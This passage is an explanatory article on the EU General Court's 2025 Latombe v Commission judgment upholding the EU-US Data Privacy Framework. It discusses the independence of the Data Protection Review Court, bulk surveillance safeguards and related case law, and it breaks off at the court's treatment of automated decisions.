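# Latombe v Commission: the 2025 EU ruling on data transfers to the United States and its aftermath

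## What did Philippe Latombe challenge, and how did the case arise?

*Latombe v Commission* (Case T-553/23) is a judgment of the General Court of the European Union on transfers of personal data from the EU to the United States. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French National Assembly, challenged a decision of 10 July 2023 by the European Commission, the EU's executive, to approve the EU-US Data Privacy Framework (DPF). The DPF allows certified American organisations to receive personal data from the EU. Two earlier arrangements of the same kind had failed in court, in 2015 and 2020. The General Court dismissed Latombe's action on 3 September 2025. He appealed (Case C-703/25 P), and the appeal was still undecided in November 2026.

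The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) consists of two courts. The General Court, the lower of the two, heard Latombe's action. The Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law and answers questions of EU law that national courts refer to it.

### Why EU law restricts data exports

Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 turns that right into detailed duties for companies and public bodies. A company could escape those duties by moving the data to a country with weaker rules, and the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) gave this risk as a reason for strictness in its *Schrems* judgment (2015). A data protection authority in Paris or Dublin may also lack the power to act on misuse abroad, and the person affected then has to turn to the foreign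 country's authorities and courts. The CJEU (2020) stressed this difficulty in its next ruling on the subject.

The GDPR therefore allows exports only on conditions. The most convenient basis for an exporter is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds under Article 45 GDPR that a non-EU country protects personal data well enough. Transfers to that country then need no further authorisation, according to the court's press release on the Latombe judgment, *Protection des données* (CJEU, 2025). The 2023 decision serves exporters in the 27 member states, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, according to Pingen and Wahl (2025), in *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*. In the United States, it covers only organisations on a list that the Department of Commerce keeps. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, put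 their number at more than 2,800 in October 2025.

Where no adequacy decision exists, exporters can use standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved data protection terms that the sender and recipient both sign. Because a contract does not bind a foreign government, the CJEU required exporters who use the clauses to check, case by case, whether the law of the destination country allows the recipient to honour them, and to stop the transfer if it does not. An adequacy decision relieves exporters of most of that work.

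The decision also binds the national data protection authorities. Until the EU courts declare it invalid, an authority cannot block a transfer to a certified company on the ground that American law is inadequate. The authority must still examine complaints made on that ground, and if it finds one convincing, it must go to a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice.

### "Essentially equivalent"

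The EU legislature never defined "adequate" in the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, so the Court of Justice supplied a definition in 2015. A non-EU country's laws or international obligations must in fact protect fundamental rights to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The protection need not be identical, and the country may use different means if they prove effective in practice. The court therefore told the Commission to examine both a country's rules and how it applies them, and to recheck its finding periodically. Because a wrong finding could harm so many people, the court also narrowed the Commission's discretion and called for strict judicial review.

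Ten years later, the General Court restated all this at the start of its reasoning in *Arrêt du Tribunal (dixième chambre élargie)* (2025), the French text of the judgment. It added that it would assess the Commission's decision based on the law and facts as they stood when the Commission adopted it.

The General Court's use of *substantiellement équivalent* is not evidence of a weaker test. In an early commentary, Allioui wrote that the Court of Justice had used "essential equivalence" and "substantial equivalence" interchangeably, whereas the General Court kept only "substantial" and seemed to give the phrase a reduced scope. But the French judgment uses those words when it summarises what the Court of Justice decided in 2015 and 2020. They were already the usual French wording, and the CJEU's French press releases on both rulings contain them. The phrase becomes "essentially equivalent"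 in English, as in the English press release on Latombe's case, which the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC) reproduced in *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025). A reader made much the same point in a comment under Allioui's article, noting that a single paragraph of the French text of the 2020 judgment has *essentiellement* instead. Allioui also makes a separate criticism that does not depend on the wording, which is that the General Court applied the test more leniently than the Court of Justice would have done.

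### The fall of Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield

Both earlier rulings arose from one complaint. Max Schrems, an Austrian who had used Facebook since 2008, asked the Irish data protection commissioner in June 2013 to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. Edward Snowden had just revealed the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes. The commissioner refused to investigate, partly because the Commission had found American data protection adequate in 2000, under a scheme called Safe Harbour. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

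Under Safe Harbour, American companies self-certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. More than 3,200 had done so by September 2013. The principles did not bind American public authorities, and companies had to set them aside wherever they conflicted with national security requirements. In Schrems I, the CJEU noted that the Commission had not found that any American rules limited state access to the data, or that there was effective legal protection against such access. Proceedings before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, concerned commercial disputes and could not help someone with a complaint about an intelligence service. The court declared the Safe Harbour decision invalid without examining the content of the privacy principles, because the Commission had never stated that the United States "in fact" ensured adequate protection.

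The Commission tried again in 2016 with Privacy Shield, this time describing American surveillance law and its safeguards. The Court of Justice struck that decision down too, in Schrems II on 16 July 2020. Two of the Court's findings shaped what followed.

One concerned surveillance without adequate limits or judicial oversight. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a special American court approved whole surveillance programmes once a year and did not consider whether the agencies had chosen individual targets properly. The CJEU found that Section 702 did not limit the power it conferred or provide guarantees for foreigners whom the agencies might target. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order, also gave agencies access to data on its way to the United States without any judicial review. Another presidential directive, PPD-28, restrained the agencies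 but permitted bulk collection, the gathering of large quantities of signals intelligence without identifiers that single out a target. The CJEU thought the scope of that permission was not clear and precise enough. The US government had also conceded, in answer to a question from the judges, that PPD-28 gave individuals no rights they could enforce in court.

The CJEU's other finding was that the ombudsperson Privacy Shield offered Europeans fell short of Article 47 of the Charter, which guarantees an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal. The United States had given the role to a senior coordinator for information technology diplomacy in the State Department, who was appointed by, and reported to, the Secretary of State. Nothing in the Commission's decision protected this official against dismissal. The court also saw no sign that the ombudsperson could issue decisions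 binding on the intelligence services. There was a political commitment that the services would correct violations, but no legal safeguard on which a complainant could rely.

### The American response and the path of a complaint

After Schrems II, the Commission opened talks with Washington. On 7 October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, and the Attorney General supplemented it with a regulation that created the Data Protection Review Court (DPRC). The main changes applied to the government. The order requires signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, and it replaces the ombudsperson with a two-stage procedure. Nash (2025) notes in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that companies still certify voluntarily, overseen by the Department of Commerce and the FTC, much as they did under the two failed schemes.

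A woman in Lyon might suspect that an American intelligence agency has read messages she sent through a certified provider. She can complain to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, without having to prove that any agency collected her data. The CNIL checks the complaint and forwards it to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer (CLPO), an official in the US office of the Director of National Intelligence. The CLPO investigates with access to classified files and, if there was a violation, orders the agency to remedy it, for instance by deleting the data. The woman then receives a standard reply that the CLPO either found no violation or ordered a remedy, which neither confirms nor denies that anyone spied on her.

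If she is dissatisfied, she can apply to the DPRC, again through the CNIL. Three DPRC judges then review the CLPO's decision. She takes no part in the hearing and cannot see the file, so the judges appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, to put her side of the case. Their ruling binds the intelligence agencies, whereas it was never clear that the ombudsperson could bind them. She then receives another standard notice like the first.

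The procedure addresses the complaint about binding powers fairly directly. Whether the DPRC is independent is harder to settle, because it belongs to the executive branch and was created by an executive order and a regulation, not an act of Congress. The Commission nevertheless found the new rules sufficient and adopted its third adequacy decision for the United States on 10 July 2023.

### Latombe and his reasons for suing

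Latombe sits in the French National Assembly for the centrist Mouvement Démocrate. Some press reports wrongly call him a member of the European Parliament, including Seynaeve's *Initial appeal against adequacy decision on transfer of data* and heise online's *Data transfer to US*, though the heise article also gives his seat correctly. He was also a member of the CNIL's board, but he did not sue as a deputy or as a board member. In a press release quoted in Hogan Lovells's *Member of French Parliament lodges first request for annulment*, he wrote that he was acting "as a simple citizen of the Union". He told the court that he used various online platforms that collect his personal data and transfer them to the United States.

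Latombe's objections were political as well as legal. Seynaeve quotes him describing the DPF as "a profoundly unbalanced system" that harmed EU law and, in the end, the people it protects. He called the long run of failed agreements an "interminable soap opera" and deplored the lack of debate before the Commission acted. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, he also complained that the negotiations had followed an American perspective and disregarded the European Parliament's criticisms.

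Latombe also wanted to move quickly. Schrems and his organisation noyb were planning their own challenge, and Latombe thought his would be faster, according to Mondaq's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Drama*. Schrems had gone through a national authority and a national court before reaching the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Latombe used Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a private person ask the General Court directly to annul an EU measure. Applicants who use this route must meet a strict test of standing, and whether Latombe met it remained unresolved throughout the case.

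### From application to judgment

Latombe lodged his action on 6 September 2023, according to the official notice, *Asunto T-553/23* (Publications Office of the EU, 2023). It was the first court challenge to the DPF and came less than two months after the Commission's decision. The application reportedly ran to 33 pages, with numerous annexes.

He also asked the court to suspend the decision while the case was pending. The President of the General Court refused on 12 October 2023 for lack of urgency, as the order's official title states (Publications Office of the EU, *Zaak T-553/23 R*, 2023). To obtain such interim relief, an applicant has to show that serious and irreparable harm is imminent. Mondaq reports that Latombe described the general drawbacks of the DPF without explaining what damage he himself would suffer. He said he used Microsoft 365, Google and Doctolib, a medical booking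 service, but he offered no evidence that they would send his data to certified organisations and did not specify what kind of data was at stake. A strong case on the merits can hardly ever make up for failing to show such harm, so the refusal did not indicate how the court would view his legal arguments.

On 1 December 2023 the Commission asked the court to reject the whole action as inadmissible. Ireland and the United States both intervened on its side. The judgment lists five pleas, the legal grounds on which Latombe sought annulment:

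| Provision | Latombe's complaint |
|---|---|
| Articles 3 and 4 of Regulation No 1/1958, on the EU's official languages | The decision was available only in English when he sued |
| Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, on privacy and personal data | American agencies collect data in bulk without prior approval by a court or independent authority |
| Article 47 of the Charter and Article 45(2) GDPR | The DPRC is not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law |
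| Article 22 GDPR | The DPF does not adequately regulate decisions that rest solely on automated processing |
| Article 32 GDPR, read with Article 45(2) | The DPF does not guarantee the security of the data |

A five-judge chamber of the General Court heard the parties on 1 April 2025. At the hearing Latombe dropped the language plea, leaving four. The court rejected all four in its judgment of 3 September 2025. Because the action failed on its merits, the court saw no need to rule on the Commission's objection to admissibility. It took the pleas out of order, beginning with the independence of the DPRC.

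## Why did the court accept the Data Protection Review Court as independent?

Article 47 of the Charter guarantees a tribunal that is independent, impartial and "previously established by law". Latombe argued that the DPRC was neither independent nor established by law, calling it a para-judicial body that depended on the executive. The General Court rejected both complaints. It held that American rules protect the DPRC's judges from political pressure well enough, even though the Attorney General, rather than Congress, created the body.

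The court took its standard of independence from earlier rulings of the Court of Justice, including a 2021 judgment against Poland on disciplinary proceedings against judges. Under that standard, a tribunal must take orders from nobody and keep an equal distance from both sides. It also needs rules on its members' appointment, term of office and removal that leave people with no legitimate doubt about its neutrality.

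### Who controls the judges

Latombe argued that the DPRC was not independent because it reviews decisions by the CLPO, who is part of the intelligence establishment. The court considered the CLPO's position irrelevant because the DPRC exists to check the CLPO. The DPRC's judges review each case in full. They consider submissions from the complainant, the agencies and the special advocate as well as the CLPO's file, and they can replace the CLPO's decision with their own. An intelligence agency that disagrees with the CLPO can also ask for a review. The court added that the CLPO has some protection anyway, since only the Director of National Intelligence can dismiss the CLPO, and only for cause.

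Latombe also objected to how DPRC judges are appointed. The Attorney General, who heads the Department of Justice and sits in the president's cabinet, appoints them after consulting the Secretary of Commerce, the Director of National Intelligence and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). Latombe said that the PCLOB, an agency that oversees the executive's work to protect privacy and civil liberties, depended on the executive. The court replied that the PCLOB is part of the executive branch but that its founding statute makes it independent. The president appoints its five members for six years with the Senate's approval, no more than three may come from one party, and none may hold another federal post.

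The court then listed the rules that limit the Attorney General's influence over the DPRC:

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Size | At least six judges |
| Eligibility | Practising lawyers with experience in privacy and national security law, at least half of them with previous experience as judges; nobody who worked for the executive in the previous two years |
| Term | Four years, renewable, with no other government job during that time |
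| Removal | Only by the Attorney General, and only for misconduct, malfeasance, breach of security, neglect of duty or incapacity |
| Panels | Three judges, whom a Justice Department office assigns in rotation, with a special advocate to assist them |
| Decisions | Written, by majority, final, and binding on the agencies and the government |

The removal rule and the binding decisions were important to the General Court's conclusion because they correct the two defects the Court of Justice had found in the Privacy Shield ombudsperson. Other features are less reassuring about independence. A judge who hopes for a second term needs the Attorney General's goodwill, and the General Court did not discuss whether that might influence rulings. The Attorney General also appoints the special advocate, who has no lawyer-client relationship with the complainant.

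Latombe's remaining argument on independence was that the regulation protects the judges only from the Attorney General's "day-to-day supervision", leaving room for other kinds. The court answered that Executive Order 14086 also bars the Attorney General and the agencies from obstructing or improperly influencing the DPRC's work, and it pointed again to the limits on removing judges. It did not say what kinds of supervision remain possible.

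The court took much of its description of the DPRC from the Commission's own decision, and noted several times that Latombe had not contested that description. Nash thought the outcome might reflect the weakness of Latombe's arguments more than the strength of the framework.

### "Established by law"

The court acknowledged that the Attorney General, whose regulation created the DPRC, is the president's principal legal adviser. It also explained, in paragraph 67, that EU law requires a tribunal to be "established by law" so that the legislature regulates the organisation of the judicial system rather than leaving it to the executive's discretion. On that reading, Latombe seemed to have a strong case.

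The court reached the opposite result. It reasoned that the requirement is closely linked to independence, since both serve the rule of law and the separation of powers. It recalled that the Court of Justice decides whether there has been a breach through an overall assessment, asking whether the circumstances raise legitimate doubts about the judges. It also cited the European Court of Human Rights, which accepts judges appointed by the executive if they are free from pressure once in office. It therefore concluded, in paragraph 71, that one must look beyond the formal nature of the text that creates a tribunal and check whether that text contains sufficient guarantees of independence. It found that the DPRC's rules contain such guarantees.

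This conclusion goes further than the precedents the court summarised. Those on the overall assessment and on pressure from the executive concerned the appointment of judges, and did not establish that the executive may create a tribunal without the legislature. The court had also called the right to a tribunal established by law an autonomous right. Yet under its test, that right adds little to the requirement of independence, because the origin of a court matters little if its judges have enough protection.

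The DPRC's protection is less durable because it rests on a regulation rather than an act of Congress. According to the court, the US Supreme Court allows an Attorney General to delegate decisions to an independent body, and the delegation then binds the executive. While the regulation remains in force, the government cannot revise or revoke a DPRC ruling, and the Attorney General cannot take back the power to decide a case. But the executive can repeal the regulation. An act of Congress would have prevented the government from abolishing the body that supervises it, which is the purpose that paragraph 67 describes.

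Two points support the General Court. The Attorney General adopted the regulation under a statutory power, so the DPRC has at least an indirect basis in legislation. And in Schrems II the Court of Justice accepted that a "body" outside the judiciary could provide effective protection if its guarantees were essentially equivalent to those of Article 47. The General Court relied on this to find it irrelevant that the DPRC is not a federal court established under Article III of the US Constitution. However, the Schrems II passage does not settle whether the executive may set up a tribunal alone, which is a separate question from whether a tribunal must belong to the judiciary.

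On the day of the judgment, Max Schrems's main criticism in noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers* (2025) was that the DPRC rested on a presidential order and could therefore disappear "in a Second". He added that anyone who knew the EU's cases on Poland or Hungary would need "a lot of mental flexibility" to accept it as an independent court. noyb was reacting to the press release, and its account is slightly inaccurate because the DPRC's direct source is the Attorney General's regulation. His criticism still holds, since the executive controls both the order and the regulation.

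The comparison with Poland and Hungary is harder to assess. EU treaties bind both countries directly, whereas the United States only has to offer equivalent protection by its own means. That difference could justify accepting an unusual type of court, but it is a weaker reason to accept one that the executive can abolish, especially since the General Court took its definition of independence partly from a Polish case.

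Other commentators were more positive. Mondaq's *Privacy Across the Atlantic* described the ruling as a significant milestone and a strong signal in favour of the American reforms, particularly the DPRC, and expressed "cautious optimism" that businesses would get the stability they had long wanted. Nash, who is otherwise sceptical, thinks a president would be unlikely to revoke Executive Order 14086 without also wanting to end the adequacy decision, because revocation would make data transfers more expensive and legally uncertain. This is a good practical reason to expect the DPRC to last, but it depends on political interest, and in Schrems II a political commitment by the US government was not enough to save the ombudsperson.

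### Why the court looked only at 2023

Donald Trump had been back in office for more than seven months when the court ruled. The court did not consider changes after July 2023 because, under the rule it had stated at the outset, later events cannot affect the validity of an EU measure.

In Schrems I, by contrast, the Court of Justice held that a court examining an adequacy decision must also consider circumstances that arose after the Commission adopted it. This was important for Safe Harbour, which the Commission had approved 13 years before the Snowden revelations. Allioui regards the General Court's rule as a departure from Schrems I.

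The type of action probably explains much of the difference. In Schrems I, the Irish court needed to know whether a decision from 2000 still prevented the national authority from investigating a complaint. Latombe asked the General Court to annul a new decision, and in such cases the EU courts ask whether the institution acted lawfully at the time. According to Nash, this is why the court could not examine later developments. Both precedents the court cited for its rule were also annulment cases.

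The type of action does not fully explain the difference, however. The General Court stated the rule for EU measures in general, without mentioning the type of action. It also did not discuss the passage in Schrems I on later circumstances, although it had just cited another part of that judgment. Protection in a foreign country can deteriorate after the Commission has approved it, however a case reaches the EU courts. If the difference does lie in the type of action, an adequacy decision could survive an annulment action, and the Court of Justice could still declare it invalid in a later case referred by a national court.

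When the General Court rejected Latombe's argument about the appointment of DPRC judges, it pointed to the Commission's duty to respond to changes after 2023. Article 3 of the adequacy decision requires the Commission to continuously monitor the American legal framework, including how people exercise their rights and how public authorities access data. If the Commission has indications that protection is no longer adequate, it must inform the US authorities and, if necessary, suspend, amend or repeal the decision, or narrow its scope. This duty may limit the damage if the judges lose their independence, but it is not evidence that they were independent in 2023.

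### The removals at the PCLOB

One such change had already happened. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of the PCLOB, asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and Trump dismissed them. He also removed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, which left the board without the three members it needs for a quorum.

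LeBlanc and Felten sued over their dismissals. The law on the PCLOB does not expressly prevent the president from dismissing members, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). But Judge Reggie Walton ruled on 21 May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful because Congress had designed the board as a nonpartisan group of experts. He wrote that letting the president dismiss members freely would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

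In July 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington suspended Walton's order until it could decide the government's appeal (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The Justice Department argued that the statute did not clearly protect members from removal (MLex, *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*, 2025). In October the appeals court paused the case to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which in June 2026 expanded the president's power to dismiss officials.

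The PCLOB dispute was still open in mid-November 2026. On 13 November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the dismissed members. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that an appeals panel was considering removals at two government boards. One of them was probably the PCLOB.

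Even a victory for LeBlanc and Felten would not restore the board that the General Court described. Felten's term had expired in January 2025, and Walton recognised in his order (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that Felten could stay on for at most one more year. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. Beth Williams, who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term, was the only remaining member in April 2026. She and LeBlanc would still be one short of a quorum unless the president appointed someone else.

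The board still publishes staff reports under rules it adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum, according to a spokesperson in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In one of these reports, PCLOB (2025) staff wrote that no intelligence agency had yet had a significant incident of non-compliance with Executive Order 14086. Williams also met the responsible EU commissioner, Michael McGrath, on 20 July 2026 to discuss the board's continuing role under the order, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*.

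The removals do not change the rules for DPRC judges, because the Attorney General only has to consult the PCLOB, not follow its advice. But they weaken the oversight that the General Court counted among the DPRC's safeguards. A board with one member cannot be bipartisan, and the dismissals show that a president was willing to remove members of a body the court had considered independent by design.

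### One known complaint

No complaint is publicly known to have reached the DPRC. According to DataGuidance, the CLPO had received no complaint that met the formal requirements as of early November 2024. The ODNI, where the CLPO works, mentioned the first one in its report on 2024. In the latest public count, from November 2025, the PCLOB stated that the CLPO had received one qualifying complaint and was still deciding it, so the complaint could not yet go to the DPRC.

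The PCLOB planned to review the complaints procedure once the CLPO had decided that case, according to MLex's *US civil liberties board to review data-framework redress after complaint decision* (2025). The General Court had described a yearly review as the board's duty and as one of the checks on the DPRC. The PCLOB, however, said that Executive Order 14086 only "encouraged" it to carry out such reviews.

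The lack of cases matters because the Court of Justice requires foreign safeguards to prove effective in practice. The complaints procedure began operating on 10 July 2023, the day the Commission adopted its decision. Under the General Court's rule on timing, the judges could therefore assess the DPRC only by its written rules.

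## Why did the court accept bulk collection without prior approval, and what did it say about automated decisions?

Latombe objected under Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter that American intelligence agencies can collect Europeans' data in bulk without prior permission from a court or independent authority. Nobody disputed that they can, but the General Court upheld the Commission's finding of essential equivalence. It held that EU law requires judicial review of such collection only afterwards, and that the DPRC, which it had just accepted as independent, provides that review.

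### Which surveillance the court considered

The court first distinguished between surveillance inside and outside the United States. Inside the country, agencies may carry out only targeted collection, which American law does not define but which usually means collection aimed at a specific person, account or other identified target. Outside it, agencies must still prefer targeted collection, but they may collect in bulk, including from data on its way from the EU, if they need information for an approved intelligence priority and cannot reasonably obtain it by targeting. The Commission's decision also mentions "mass" collection, meaning indiscriminate collection without limits or safeguards, which American law does not permit anywhere.

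Latombe's application referred to both mass and bulk collection, but he argued only about bulk collection. The General Court therefore considered only the bulk collection of data in transit from the EU to certified organisations. It did not consider data that American or European agencies might collect on EU territory.

It also left out Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a central issue in Schrems II. Latombe said that Section 702 let agencies collect foreigners' data in bulk. The court answered briefly that the section authorises only targeted collection and was therefore irrelevant. But in 2020 the Court of Justice had faulted Section 702 for its lack of limits and guarantees, not for permitting bulk collection. Because Latombe's plea was about bulk collection, the General Court never decided whether Executive Order 14086 had fixed those defects.

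This omission matters to the DPF's other critics. *The Challenge to EU-US Data flows Before The General Court in Latombe* (Fahey, 2025) recounts noyb's objection that data sent to American providers would still end up in PRISM and Upstream, two surveillance programmes that operate under Section 702. On the day of the judgment, Schrems told noyb that Latombe's case had been "a rather narrow challenge".

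### What Schrems II required

Latombe argued that bulk collection still lacked judicial oversight, one of the defects the Court of Justice had found in Schrems II. The General Court found nothing in Schrems II to suggest that an independent authority must approve bulk collection in advance. It read that ruling's objection about judicial oversight together with paragraphs 186 to 197, which deal with remedies and the Privacy Shield ombudsperson. It concluded that a decision authorising bulk collection "must, at a minimum, be subject to ex post judicial review", as quoted in English in PPC Land's *EU court dismisses challenge to US data privacy framework in Latombe case*. The court considered this requirement met because the DPRC can review complaints about bulk collection and its rulings bind the agencies.

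The first part of this reasoning fits the wording of Schrems II, where the Court of Justice objected that there was no oversight at all and did not specify when oversight must take place. But the Court had no need to discuss timing in 2020, because Executive Order 12333 provided for no judicial oversight at any stage. Its silence on timing therefore does not prove that later review is always enough.

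The court's reliance on the DPRC is harder to defend. Paragraphs 186 to 197 concern Article 47 of the Charter, which gives individuals a remedy, while Articles 7 and 8 require surveillance itself to stay within what is strictly necessary. The DPRC acts only on individual complaints and does not routinely examine decisions to start a bulk operation.

### The limits in Executive Order 14086

Schrems II also required clear and precise rules on the scope of bulk collection. The General Court found them in Executive Order 14086, whose contents Latombe did not contest:

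- Agencies must give priority to targeted collection.
- They may collect in bulk for only six purposes: protection against terrorism, espionage, weapons of mass destruction, cyber threats, threats to American or allied personnel, and transnational crime.
- They must use technical measures to limit the data to what an approved priority requires and to reduce the collection of irrelevant information.
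- They may query the collected data only where this is necessary for an approved priority and one of the six purposes, under procedures that take account of people's privacy whatever their nationality.

The order requires all signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate. It also forbids agencies to use signals intelligence to suppress criticism, to disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race or religion, or to give American companies a competitive advantage.

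These are real restrictions, but the executive applies them. The Director of National Intelligence proposes the priorities and the president approves them, but the CLPO must first assess whether each priority serves a legitimate objective and takes privacy into account. This is the closest thing to an advance check in the court's account, although the CLPO works in the Director's office and assesses general priorities, not individual bulk operations.

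### The La Quadrature du Net judgments

Latombe found more explicit support in *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 Court of Justice ruling. It allowed states to make telecoms providers collect traffic and location data in real time, but only on people reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism, and only after review by a court or independent administrative body. The General Court called the ruling irrelevant because it concerned data that providers collect about suspects, whereas Latombe's case concerned bulk collection by foreign agencies.

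That distinction is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the authorities need prior approval to track one terrorism suspect but not to collect the communications of many people whom nobody suspects. One possible reason is that tracking a known person reveals more about that person than a store of unread messages does. The 2020 ruling was also less strict about untargeted measures. As Zalnieriute (2022) notes in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, it let member states require indiscriminate data retention when they face serious threats to national security. The General Court did not discuss either point.

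The General Court itself asked the parties about a second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, from 2024, on a French authority that pursues online copyright infringement. The Court of Justice had held that the authority could identify the user of an IP address without prior review if that was its only aim. It needed prior review before linking the user's identity to the work they had shared and sending them a letter about the infringement. (Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble?* (2025) mistakenly attributes these copyright facts to the 2020 judgment.) The General Court declined to apply this judgment too, because copyright enforcement differs from intelligence work. But in the 2024 judgment, the need for prior review depended on how seriously the authority interfered with privacy, and the General Court did not compare how serious the two kinds of interference were.

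Allioui sees a pattern in these choices, with the General Court setting aside the Court of Justice's demanding rulings on intelligence services and drawing mainly on the European Court of Human Rights, which gives states more latitude.

### Big Brother Watch

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights. It is not an EU court, but EU courts must read Article 7 of the Charter in the light of its privacy rulings. Latombe relied on its leading judgment on bulk surveillance, which followed the Snowden revelations and concerned British intelligence. The General Court accepted that the judgment was relevant, because bulk interception in the British case could include the kind of collection at issue in Latombe's.

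In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications in bulk and initially stores them.
2. It applies selectors, such as an email address, to find messages of interest.
3. Analysts examine the selected material.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them in reports or shares them.

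Because the intrusion into privacy grows with each stage of the operation, the Strasbourg judges required safeguards throughout. An authority must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, a body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the start, and there must be supervision, and independent review afterwards. The authorising body need not be a court, but it must know the operation's purpose and the communication routes the agency is likely to intercept.

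The General Court gave two reasons why the lack of prior authorisation did not make American protection inadequate. First, Latombe's plea concerned only the initial collection, where safeguards matter less than they do later. Second, prior authorisation is one of several safeguards that together are fundamental to a lawful system. American law supplied others, including clear rules, the DPRC, and supervision by the PCLOB, inspectors general, the president's Intelligence Oversight Board and committees of Congress.

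The argument about the initial stage fits the Strasbourg judgment poorly, because the European Court of Human Rights required independent authorisation at that very stage, "when the object and scope of the operation are being defined". The General Court also treated the later stages inconsistently. It excluded them when measuring the intrusion but counted the American rules on querying collected data among the safeguards. It quoted the Strasbourg judges as giving states wide discretion in choosing an interception system, but omitted the rest of the sentence, which says that this discretion must be narrower when states operate one.

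The argument that authorisation is one element among several has better support. The Strasbourg court said it would make a "global assessment" of a surveillance system and accepted that strong guarantees could compensate for broadly worded grounds for interception. Zalnieriute, who thinks the judgment far too permissive, finds it unclear whether any single safeguard is mandatory and suggests that a state could lack one or several without violating the Convention. Three of the Strasbourg judges complained in a separate opinion that the criteria were not clearly "self-standing minimum standards". These criticisms were not written to defend the DPF, but they support the General Court's position, as does the rule that equivalent protection need not be identical.

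The outcome of the British case points the other way:

| Safeguard | British system in *Big Brother Watch* | American system in *Latombe* |
|---|---|---|
| Independent authorisation at the outset | None; a government minister issued the warrants | None |
| Categories of selectors stated in the authorisation | None | Not examined |
| Supervision | An independent commissioner, whom the Strasbourg court found effective | The PCLOB, inspectors general and other bodies |
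| Review afterwards | A tribunal that offered a "robust judicial remedy" | The DPRC |

The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that the British system violated the right to privacy, despite its effective supervision and robust tribunal, according to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021). The finding rested on three deficiencies together. Two are the first two in the table, and the third was that British agencies could use selectors linked to identifiable people without prior internal authorisation. The judgment therefore does not establish that a lack of independent authorisation is always enough for a violation, but it makes it difficult to treat later review as a sufficient substitute.

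### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

Finally, Latombe supported his argument about prior approval with an opinion of 28 February 2023 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national data protection authorities cooperate. The General Court replied that such opinions do not bind the Commission. It added that the EDPB had not treated the lack of prior approval as decisive by itself, but had said that the assessment depended on all the circumstances, including later judicial review and a means of redress.

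According to the law firm Wiggin, the EDPB welcomed the measures to protect the DPRC's independence but was concerned that bulk collection required neither prior approval by an independent authority nor independent review afterwards by a court or similar body. It apparently did not regard the DPRC's handling of individual complaints as the review that bulk collection needed, whereas the General Court treated the two as the same in its reading of Schrems II. Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board issues opinion on EU-US data transfers* reports that the EDPB also recommended that the Commission adopt the decision only once all American intelligence agencies had updated their policies to implement the executive order.

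### Secret additions to the six purposes

Executive Order 14086 lets the president add to the six permitted purposes of bulk collection and, in some circumstances, keep the addition secret. Latombe argued that people could then not know the rules under which agencies handle their data. He relied on *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that secret surveillance must have a legal basis that is accessible and foreseeable. To be foreseeable, the rules must clearly define the limits on people's privacy, but they need not let people predict when someone will intercept their calls.

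The General Court rejected the complaint for three reasons. The president may add purposes only in response to new national security needs, such as a new or heightened threat. The Director of National Intelligence must publish additions unless the president considers publication a security risk. Even if an addition stays secret, the order's other limits still apply, and people can complain to the CLPO and the DPRC.

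The last reason has some force, because a complainant does not have to know why an agency collected the data. But Latombe objected to the secret additions, and the publication rule does not cover those the president decides not to publish. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights said that domestic law should clearly set out the grounds on which the authorities may approve bulk interception, and people cannot read a seventh purpose added in secret, even if the agencies follow the rest of the order.

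### Automated decisions

Latombe's next plea concerned automated decisions by companies. Article 22 GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The adequacy decision contains no equivalent rule for certified American companies. The General Court held that it did not need one, because the GDPR already applies in most cases and American law covers the areas where the remaining cases are most likely to arise.

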